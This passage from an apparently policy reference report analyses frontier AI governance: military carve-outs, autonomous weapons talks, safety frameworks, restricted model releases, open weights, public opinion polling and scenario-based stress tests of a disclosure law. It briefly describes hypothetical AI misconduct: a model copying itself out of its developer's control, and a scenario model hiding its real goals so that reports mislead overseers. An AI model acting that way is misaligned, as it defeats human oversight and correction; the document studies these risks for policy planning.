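California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A contract that forbade a company to publish its model's results on hacking tests could override the duty to summarise them, but one that didn't mention publication would not. New York defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model there would probably not count as a developer.

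Better relations between governments would change these military exclusions less than they would change the rules for companies, because even close allies keep military secrets from each other. Allies could still warn each other about accidents without opening their weapons programmes to inspection. If relations worsen, each government has a reason to move more of its AI work into military projects, which would leave a larger share of the risk outside oversight.

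### Rules for autonomous weapons

The EU leaves military AI to international law, but states have no treaty specifically about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

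The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Some observers suggest negotiating outside it. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did this, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many countries and put some moral pressure on the rest, but it might leave out the countries best able to build the weapons.

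The United States is meanwhile reorganising its forces to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). On that timetable, it would start before the Geneva talks are likely to finish.

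A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which could attach conditions such as regular reports on accidents. But the officials in charge of the project wrote in their 30 November memo that, if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A command created that way would probably be weaker and subject to fewer conditions.

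Laws on frontier models would miss many autonomous weapons even if they covered military AI. A drone can recognise a tank with a small specialised program trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Frontier models are more likely to help with intelligence, planning and cyberattacks. A weapons treaty and oversight of frontier AI therefore can't replace each other.

Rivals on reasonable terms might start with a narrow rule, such as requiring a person to approve certain strikes. But rivals preparing for war have an incentive to reject such a rule, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

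### When one government is customer, funder, tester and regulator

A government that buys AI for its armed forces may want the same abilities that its safety regulator fears. Suppose a public institute finds that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. The regulator has a reason to delay the model's release and warn the power companies, while the military has a reason to acquire the model and keep the systems' weaknesses secret. If the government also helped pay for the developer's data centre, a delay costs it money.

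Some of these roles already overlap. The US Commerce Department promotes American business, restricts chip exports and houses the institute that tests frontier models. The three main proposals in Congress would also place a regulator there with the power to block dangerous models. Britain faces a conflict between testing and regulation, because of fears that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

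The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the agency in 1974. Governments could separate their AI roles in the same way, but few specialists can test a frontier model, and dividing them among several agencies might leave each one too weak. Governments could instead require testers to send their findings to the legislature as well as to ministers, so that a minister who wanted to buy a model could not quietly ignore a failed test.

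Foreign testers can also help because they have no contract with the developer to protect, but this works only between governments that trust each other with the model. A government without such partners depends more on separating the roles at home, but its security agencies probably have more influence in that situation.

### Should governments control AI laboratories?

Governments are considering "soft nationalization", according to an opinion article in the magazine UN Today. A government could, for example, control a laboratory by attaching conditions to its contracts, placing officials inside the company, claiming a veto over releases or taking ownership.

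Supporters of closer state control can argue that without it, a private company may decide who receives a powerful cyber weapon. A state might also protect model weights better against foreign spies, and it could stop its own companies from racing each other. In one case of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, having two teams instead of five cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. But a merger under state control might make the remaining rivals more hostile or their race more urgent, which would remove some of that benefit.

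The main objection to state control is political. According to UN Today, some policymakers fear that it could lead to a monopoly and then to tyranny. A government with exclusive use of the best models could turn them against its opponents, and no independent regulator would have authority over it.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that complete control is possible. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while computing gets cheaper, so an expensive ability costs roughly a tenth as much within about 12 months. A government that took over three laboratories might soon find the same ability in dozens of others. Ball also argues that a single central regulator would adapt too slowly.

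A government takeover could also remove a laboratory from the laws that now cover it. If the US government acquired a developer and reserved its next model for defence, the model would never reach the EU market and New York's act would probably not apply. A takeover meant to make the most dangerous models safer could therefore leave the public knowing less about them. Legislators could prevent this by creating an independent inspector with security clearance and a duty to report to the legislature.

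The effect abroad is harder to predict. A government can make promises on behalf of a laboratory it runs, which might simplify an agreement between states that want one. Without such an agreement, China would probably see an American takeover as a weapons programme, which would strengthen the case for a Chinese equivalent.

Most of the safety benefits come from the powers to inspect a laboratory and to stop dangerous work, and neither requires ownership. The case for ownership is stronger if those powers fail, or if protecting the weights requires military security.

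### What company safety frameworks leave out

The frontier AI laws place most of their duties on private developers, and those duties rely heavily on frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds some strengths in these frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, specify who makes the decisions, and commit to withholding a model if the required safeguards are missing.

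But the frameworks focus on preventing a disaster and contain little about responding to one together. They also sort dangers into separate categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They have no explicit trigger for an in-between case that Mengesha describes, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable.

Several organisations might have to act at once if it happened. A cloud company might need to shut down the servers running the copy, while other developers checked their own systems and a government warned hospitals. Without shared plans, their first discussion of who should do what would take place during the emergency.

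Mengesha explains the gap partly through incentives. A company that prepares for an emergency pays the whole cost, but everyone shares the benefit. In experiments modelled on climate policy, investment in a common goal collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even if they wanted to cooperate. AI developers are similarly unsure which capabilities are dangerous. Unlike the players, they also face regulators and lawsuits, so the experiments suggest a problem but don't show how large it is among developers.

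The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for a set of imagined emergencies. They would state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps, such as a shutdown plan that relied on a cloud company whose own plan did not include the shutdown. Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing. They might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

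Nobody has tried this registry, and the argument for it comes mainly from other fields. It is still promising because rivals would learn much less from an emergency plan than from a test result. Governments that cooperated could run joint exercises and use one vocabulary for incidents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear accidents. A registry that was only national would help domestic organisations but miss the plans of foreign developers. Its filings could also show an enemy where the country was unprepared, which is a good reason to restrict access to them, as Mengesha suggests.

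Companies may also need an intermediary to cooperate. Ball warns that developers who share safety information directly with each other risk breaking competition law, and says a government or an authorised private body could pass it on instead.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

According to Mengesha, Anthropic has proposed that a developer may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents less harm but still loses it customers and influence.

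Suppose, hypothetically, that three developers each have safeguards that cut their yearly risk of causing a disaster from 3% to 1%, and that the risks are independent. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is 3.0% if all three keep their safeguards and 4.9% if one abandons them. If the other two then use a competitor clause to do the same, the chance rises to 8.7%, and most of the total increase comes from those two.

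The example assumes that the remaining safeguards still work after the first developer drops its own. This is true when the danger is a company losing control of its model, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that model safer. It is less true of misuse, because a criminal whom one model refuses can use another. A clause of this kind is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control.

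California penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer that lowers its safeguards under a clause in its published framework is still following it. If the developer adds the clause later, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than the reasoning behind the clause, because a developer may disregard the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. The stricter definition has little practical effect, since the act still lets developers choose their own safeguards.

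Mengesha approves of the clause's openness but notes that the clause only loosens commitments. A company could also use it to promise stronger safeguards if its competitors strengthened theirs.

To use such a clause, a company also has to know what its competitor has done. If governments share test results, a foreign institute can confirm whether a model lacks safeguards, and a common minimum standard makes such models rarer. Otherwise, the company has to rely on rumours or its own tests, and one lax country can lower the standard everywhere. National regulators could reduce this danger by requiring the company to show them its evidence before it uses the clause.

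### Who received Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, according to UN Today, it gave around 40 technology firms and selected institutions access to the model and credits to pay for using it. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, a skill that came from better general reasoning rather than special training. Anthropic restricted the release so that defenders could repair their software first.

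*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear. Caution was therefore well justified, although the model may have been less exceptional than the restriction implied.

UN Today objects that a private company chose the organisations in the programme without any government mandate or international oversight. That choice also influenced which countries became safer. A bank in Nairobi would benefit if its software came from a company in the programme that repaired the flaws. If a local firm had written the software, the bank might get no help until Anthropic or a competitor released a similar model more widely.

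Transparency laws do little about how developers choose which organisations get access to a model. Under California's act, giving a model to outside companies for their own use counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report if the model is above the training threshold. The report must describe general restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to explain why one organisation received access and another did not.

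US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models made users abroad depend on American officials as well as on an American company.

Cooperating governments could agree in advance on who should get early access to such a model. They might include anyone who maintains widely used software, in any country, and let national AI institutes check the applicants. If governments treat access as a strategic advantage, they are more likely to reserve it for allies. Excluded countries then have a stronger reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. UN Today suggests that open equivalents of the best models could be widely available within a year, so a restricted release may give defenders only a few months' head start.

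### Why disclosure loses force once weights are public

A developer's transparency report describes a model and its safeguards at release. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and change them. Ball notes that malicious users can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. The report may then be accurate about the original model but wrong about the version a criminal is using. The developer usually can't monitor the copies, so it may never hear of an incident it would otherwise have had to report.

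The duties don't pass to the person who changed the model. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and a criminal group uses 10^21, one 200,000th as many, to remove its safeguards. On the most natural reading, California's act covers only people who have themselves used more than 10^26 operations, so the group is not a frontier developer. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of harmless hobbyists and small companies.

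European law has a similar gap. Someone who puts a modified model on the EU market may count as its provider, but a group that keeps the model for its own crimes would not. The AI Act also exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences. That exemption covers systems rather than models, so it does not by itself free the publisher of a frontier model from duties under the act.

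Disclosure is still useful before a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, so the timing of a report matters more than its length. The developer can test a version without safeguards, as an attacker would use it, and warn the people who would have to defend against it.

Open weights also have benefits, as they support competition, open research and the spread of useful technology. In 2025 Ball judged that these benefits probably outweighed the added risks, even for frontier models, but thought that this could change with later models. Testing each model's abilities before publication fits that judgement better than a permanent ban or exemption.

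Any such test would need support from both the United States and China, since developers in both countries have published powerful models. Governments that can't agree have to spend more on defences that work no matter where a model comes from, such as repairing software and checking orders for dangerous genetic material.

### Cloud providers, auditors and business users

A cloud company may notice that a customer has started an enormous training run, and it can stop the run by closing the account. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws give it safety duties just for renting out computers. The American chip rule makes data-centre owners watch for Chinese customers, but a reckless American customer can pass its checks. A developer refused in one country has more places to go when governments are divided. Cooperating governments could have cloud companies report their largest customers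 in a common format, so that the developer couldn't quietly move to another country.

Proposals give auditors a more developed role than the law does. Under Ball's plan, governments would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Competition could produce better methods or lead developers to choose the most lenient auditor. Ball includes safeguards against lenient auditing, but the most careless developers could still decline to join. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), also contains a section on audits by "independent verification organizations".

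Friendly governments could recognize each other's auditors, but rivals would probably suspect a foreign auditor of spying. Protection from American lawsuits would also mean little to a developer with no customers or assets in the United States.

Business users can create risks that a developer never sees, for example by letting an AI agent make payments or control machinery without supervision. The EU's act covers businesses that use AI systems, including those abroad if people in the EU use the output. California's and New York's acts impose no duties on these businesses, but both let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. These reports could be valuable because a business is often the first to see a model misbehave in ordinary work. But unless regulators share them, a Brazilian bank and a German insurer could report the same fault without officials in either country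 learning that both reports involved the same model.

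## Does oversight depend on public licence?

Californians can report an AI incident to their state government, but they have never voted on whether companies should build frontier models there. Public licence is the public's continuing acceptance of the terms on which companies develop AI and governments supervise it. It is not a legal permit, so people can withdraw it without changing any law, for instance by protesting, refusing to use a product or voting out the politicians who allowed it.

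The idea of a public licence comes from mining, where a mine with all the right permits could still fail if its neighbours blocked the road. In 1997 James Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome, spoke of a "social licence to operate" at a World Bank meeting. A year earlier, waste from a mine that Placer Dome partly owned had poured into a river in the Philippines.

A permit has an issuer, written terms and usually an expiry date, but a social licence has none of these. A mining company could therefore hold a meeting, hear few complaints and announce that it had a social licence. The researchers John Owen and Deanna Kemp argued in 2013 that the mining industry had used the idea mainly to limit opposition. An AI developer could similarly treat its number of users as evidence of consent. But someone who uses a chatbot because their employer requires it hasn't agreed to the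 risk that a later model will help a terrorist make a virus.

### Approval, trust and a say

Public licence is easily confused with approval of AI, trust in those who govern it, or a say in the decision, but it is distinct from all three. These three can also occur separately. For example, a patient may like a new drug but distrust the company that makes it and have no vote on whether the regulator allows it.

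Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% held this view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a similar figure, 63%, in February. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it.

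Low trust in political parties and companies is a separate problem. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Polls provide less evidence about whether people feel they have a say. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing work to self-driving trucks, as saying "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

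For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the British Government Office for Science gave 32 people more time to think than a poll allows. Researchers recruited them in three locations, and each person attended one workshop in person and one online. They discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, how widely people use AI, and constraints such as laws. They then considered five scenarios for 2030 and returned to their priorities.

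The participants agreed that safety came first. They valued constraints mainly as a way to achieve it, and wanted safety measures to come before new capabilities. They also held government and regulators responsible for making AI safe.

GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been, and that participants had less preparation than in a full public deliberation. The scenarios emphasised risks, which probably made benefits harder to imagine, although participants were already more worried than excited before they saw the scenarios. A group of 32 can show how people reason about AI, but not what share of the country holds the same views. The four factors left out what other countries might do, so participants did not have to weigh safety at home against a rival country's lead in AI.

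### Which governments do people trust?

People in most countries depend partly on AI rules made by governments they can't vote for. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and Pew also asked people there about their own government. The table shows the median of the 25 national figures.

| Who regulates | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
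|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The medians don't show how widely trust varies between countries. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trust China to regulate AI, but in Kenya and Nigeria more people trust it than don't. At least six in ten people in those two countries trust the United States to do so, compared with 44% of Americans.

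These answers partly reflect general feelings about a country. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. A better American law might therefore do little to change foreign opinion.

Trusting a regulator is also different from wanting regulation. About 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI. Yet *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found weaker support for regulation in India and South Africa than in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the United States, the other five countries it studied.

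Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025. Each person chose nine times between two imaginary rules for AI at work, in policing or in war. Each rule aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

People chose rules aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation. They chose international rules only about three points more often than national ones. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. International rules are therefore least popular in the two countries whose agreement matters most. People preferred them most strongly for warfare, which the EU's AI Act and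 the Council of Europe's convention exclude.

### Would people accept limits if rivals did not?

The hypothetical rules did not mention the consequences of falling behind a rival. Four American polls come closer to addressing them. Fox News reported one, and America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, ran an older one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes a poll by Change Research, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes one by Politico.

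| Source | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 chose care |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority in favour |
| Goddard | Americans, September 2026 | Slow down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, and perhaps fall behind | Split |
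| America's New Majority Project | Americans, 2024 or earlier | Limit AI or develop it as fast as possible, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |

The results depend on how clearly the question presents the risk of losing a lead in AI. The careful option in the Fox News poll didn't mention it. Politico's question did, and respondents were divided, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In the oldest poll, thinking about China raised support for maximum speed from 19% to 33%, but limits remained more popular.

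Many Americans want AI to be safe and also want their country to lead in it. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing Chinese development, but that most preferred stricter rules when they had to choose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half rated competition with China as extremely or very important, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control.

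These questions measure how people feel about falling behind, but not how much a matching Chinese commitment would change their support for a limit. Researchers could test this by telling half of their respondents that only American companies faced a limit, and the other half that China had accepted the same limit and inspections. The difference in support between the two groups would show how much cooperation adds to public licence.

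### How opinion at home affects agreements abroad

In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game". A government bargains with other governments at one level and with its legislature, interest groups and voters at the other. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home the "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

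Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many days a year inspectors may spend in each other's data centres. In this invented example, the US Senate would approve 20 to 60 days, because inspectors would miss cheating if they had fewer and would expose secrets if they had more. Chinese leaders would accept up to 40. Both sides would then accept any number from 20 to 40.

If an AI accident frightens American voters, their demand for safety can help or hurt the chances of an agreement, depending on whether they fear the technology or China more. If they want almost any agreement that might slow the race, the Senate may accept as few as 10 days, which would widen the range of possible agreements. If they mostly fear Chinese cheating, senators may insist on at least 50 days, which would make agreement impossible. Low American trust in Chinese regulation makes the second reaction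 a serious possibility, but good verification could make it less likely.

Legislatures can object strongly to one-sided limits, as the US Senate did over climate policy. In 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also requiring developing countries to limit their emissions. President Clinton's government later signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set no emissions limits for China or India, but never asked the Senate to approve it.

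A small win-set also has an advantage. An American negotiator who can say that a hostile Senate would reject a weaker deal has a better chance of getting more inspections, as long as China believes this and still wants an agreement.

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they still need ministries, companies and the army to carry out an agreement. Public opinion matters less for some agreements than for others. The two presidents agreed to an incident channel without asking the Senate, but a binding limit on American developers would probably need a treaty or a new law.

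### What secrecy hides from voters

Governments that treat AI as a contest have more reason to hide test results and accidents, and voters then have to judge policy without them. Many Americans already misjudge which country is ahead. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although American companies have built the strongest models. Another 33% were unsure. A government that wanted public support for racing would have little reason to correct the mistake.

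In the 1960 US presidential election, John F. Kennedy criticised the government over a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Spy-plane photographs had given President Eisenhower reason to doubt that the gap existed, but he kept them secret, so voters could not take them into account.

Governments can cooperate without being open to the public. American and Chinese officials, for example, could warn each other about accidents in messages that neither public ever saw. Ding's model supports some confidentiality, because public warnings can make rivals speed up. A reasonable compromise is to report an incident to officials immediately and publish the main facts after they have fixed the problem. An independent body would decide how long to delay publication.

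### Rules that passed without public attention

Oversight can work without much public interest. Few voters have heard of the Common Reporting Standard, yet it greatly reduced hidden offshore wealth in Denmark. The FAA's ratings of foreign aviation authorities also attract little attention. Both systems put most of their direct costs on banks, airlines or governments, and ordinary people notice little change. The frontier AI laws are similar, since their main costs fall on a few large developers.

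Public demand is not enough to produce a law either. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, even though most voters favour regulation.

Public licence matters more when a rule visibly affects people or needs a legislature's approval. Governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, for example, largely in secret, and the EU and 22 of its members signed it in January 2012. Many Europeans feared that it would lead to censorship and surveillance of the internet, and large protests followed. That July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, so the EU could not ratify it.

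A strict AI agreement could end the same way if it delayed a promising medical model or closed a data centre that employed local people. Voters who first heard about the dangers after it was signed would have little reason to accept the delay or the lost jobs.

### Whose consent counts?

Even a well-informed vote in one country can't give consent for people elsewhere. If Americans voted to accept a 1% risk of an engineered pandemic in return for faster medical progress, Kenyans would share the risk without a vote. Kenyans have relatively high trust in American regulation, but trusting someone to decide is different from having authorised them to.

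International agreements give other governments some say, but only some of those governments represent their citizens well. Requiring every country's consent would let any country block a useful technology or a necessary safety rule. A more practical minimum is to warn people in other countries about serious risks, let their governments object before a release, and help them prepare.

### Assemblies, elections and courts

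A citizens' assembly is one way to seek public licence. Organisers choose a varied group by lottery, give its members time to question experts, and ask for recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed it in a referendum the next year. The referendum mattered because 99 people could not consent for the whole country. An assembly on AI could examine some confidential test results, as jurors sometimes do with sealed evidence.

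Assemblies can also be international. Before the 2021 climate summit, organisers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world for a Global Assembly, but no government had to follow its advice. Assemblies usually have this weakness, as did the GO-Science workshops.

Elections have more force but are an imprecise way to express a view on AI, because each vote also reflects views on taxes, health care and everything else. Data centres featured in several major races before the November 2026 US midterms, so some voters could express a view on AI. Voting still offers little to the 39% who trust neither party on the subject.

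People who cannot get companies or legislators to act may turn to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

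The lawsuit is a sign that the developers lack a settled public licence, because organised groups reject the terms on which the developers now work. It is weaker evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems. The institute is an advocacy group, so its wording may have favoured standards, but CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

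A judge would decide whether the companies had broken Californian law, not whether the public accepts what they do. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind five American companies and leave Chinese developers free to continue. The court would then have made a choice that divided Americans in Politico's poll.

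## Which strategies work in both a cooperative and a fragmented world?

Governments have to write AI laws without knowing whether cooperation between the United States and China will grow or shrink in the next few years. Some planners therefore look for a robust strategy, one that gives acceptable results in every plausible future, even if it is not the best strategy in any of them.

An invented example shows how this differs from choosing the option with the best average result. Suppose a global agreement would prevent 60% of the expected harm from AI in a cooperative world but only 10% in a fragmented one, while stronger defences at home would prevent 35% and 30% respectively. The agreement prevents more harm on average if the chance of a cooperative world is above 44%. But a government that can't estimate that chance, and wants to prevent at least a quarter of the harm in either world,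 should choose the defences.

The hard part is working out how a policy would perform in each world. Mengesha describes a method called Robust Decision Making, which tests strategies against hundreds of possible futures to find where each one fails. The British government uses five written scenarios instead.

### The first British scenarios

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, and later used it in its public workshops. The team grouped 27 uncertain factors into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Combining the two extremes of each of the five gives 32 possible futures. The team removed combinations that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

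Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor, and the cooperation scale runs roughly from fragmented to cooperative. The five futures score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on cooperation, so none of them is a highly cooperative world. The most cooperative future, "AI Disappoints", also has the weakest AI. If a policy did well in that future, a planner couldn't tell whether the reason was better cooperation or less dangerous technology.

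The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) left out mostly pleasant futures because it wanted to give policymakers difficult problems. But a cooperative world can have serious problems too. Its *Future risks of frontier AI*, which introduced the scenarios, mentions that a highly cooperative world with a few tightly controlled, very capable models could pose very different risks. None of the five futures describes that world.

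GO-Science also concluded that stronger international collaboration was a "low regret" aim. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because they suggest that governments struggle without cooperation but don't show how well governments would manage with it.

### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set of scenarios in June. It treats job losses as a separate, sixth factor. It includes one future with a cooperation score of 5, although the chart for that future shows about 4.

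| Future in 2030 | Capability | Security | Cooperation | Relations between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | Rivalry continues, but good cyber defences keep attacks from escalating |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | The world largely splits into American and Chinese spheres |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Allies share safety standards, but compliance with wider standards is patchy |
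| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Access to the best AI sometimes depends on political alignment |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | The AI arms race is as tense as the Cold War |

The scores are relative to what the team considered plausible by 2030. Even at a score of 5, countries agree on some standards but continue to compete militarily. In Augmented Growth, officials struggle to confirm that other countries are complying and increasingly suspect some of cheating. This still falls short of a world in which the main AI powers accept checks on each other.

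Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy offer the best comparison of high and low cooperation because they have the same capability score and similar security scores. The comparison is still imperfect because several American companies lead in the first future but only two in the second, which also has far more unemployment. The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any future is, so planners can't calculate an average result across the set.

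### Testing a disclosure law

The Government Office for Science suggests five questions for stress-testing a policy. Planners ask what would help or hinder it in each future, how its success would vary, who would gain or lose, what to change today, and which actions to prioritise, for instance because they help in several futures.

The scenarios leave out new British policies so that planners can add their own. Suppose Britain required every developer offering a frontier model there to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. The results below are this reference's own analysis.

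The law would work best in the Augmented Growth scenario, where dangerous incidents have already persuaded allies to adopt common standards. British officials could therefore compare reports with their European counterparts. Users would benefit from faster warnings, and developers would lose little because they would face similar duties elsewhere. The main weakness would be false or incomplete reports.

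In Slow Burn, the law would be easy to administer but would prevent less harm, because serious failures are rare. AI agents sometimes delete emails or documents unexpectedly, so reports of near misses would still help developers find faults.

The law would miss most of the danger in Open Frontier. Many companies publish powerful open-weight models and can't monitor the altered copies, and Western rules carry "little weight" over the leading Chinese systems. British hospitals and businesses would suffer attacks, but the companies with the reporting duty might have nothing to report.

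In Transformation Economy, the regulator would have only two main companies to watch, both American. But Britain would depend heavily on them, and pressure from the US government could threaten its access to their models. A cheap reporting duty would probably survive that pressure, though compulsory testing might not. The law would also do nothing about mass unemployment, the main problem in this scenario.

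In Take-Off, the law would mostly fail. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, and allies such as Britain get limited access several months later. The leading model also hides its real goals, so its developers could unknowingly file inaccurate reports. Each incident looks isolated, and each fix seems to work. A regulator with several years of reports might notice a common cause, but only if it had started collecting them before AI progress took off in 2029.

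The law is a low-regret policy, since it would do little damage in any of the five futures. It is not a robust strategy, because it would give acceptable results by itself in only two or three of them.

Some changes would help in several futures. In Open Frontier, reports from business users and cloud companies would reveal problems that developers never see, and in Transformation Economy they would give the regulator a second source. Reports on near misses and on models in internal use would help in Slow Burn and Take-Off. A confidential channel for whistleblowers might also help, since one warning in Take-Off comes from a leaked memo. However, most potential whistleblowers would work in the United States.

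### Five strategies compared

Many governments start with national rules and negotiate later. This protects people sooner in both worlds, and it works especially well for a place like California, where several of the most capable developers are based. The main weakness in a fragmented world is that domestic regulators can't reach some developers. In a cooperative world, governments may become attached to incompatible definitions and defend them in negotiations.

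In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend building state capacity now while delaying hard limits. They start from the possibility that AI as important as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, and a competent regulator takes years to build. They therefore want governments to hire experts, collect information, test models, protect whistleblowers and help companies secure model weights before it is clear which limits are needed.

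Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on this, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. They are much more careful about harming innovation. They cite a reporting rule proposed under President Biden as an example of a light requirement. It would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

They also want rules that officials can update quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have lowered such a threshold much faster than the legislature could.

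There is a good case for this strategy in both worlds, because skilled officials can design and check an agreement if rivals want one, and can examine a dangerous foreign model if they don't. Its success depends mainly on whether governments get a clear warning in time to act. They would in Slow Burn, but in Take-Off the model hides the danger and the race gives leaders a reason to dismiss concerns about it. Governments could reduce this problem by passing a limit now that a later event triggers automatically. The trigger would need to be something other than the model's behaviour in tests, such as the amount of computing used to train it.

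Greater state capacity could also help a government compete in an AI race or repress its opponents. To guard against abuse, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan and suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In a cooperative world, the larger risk may be that a policy of waiting misses a brief period when the United States and China are willing to accept firm limits.

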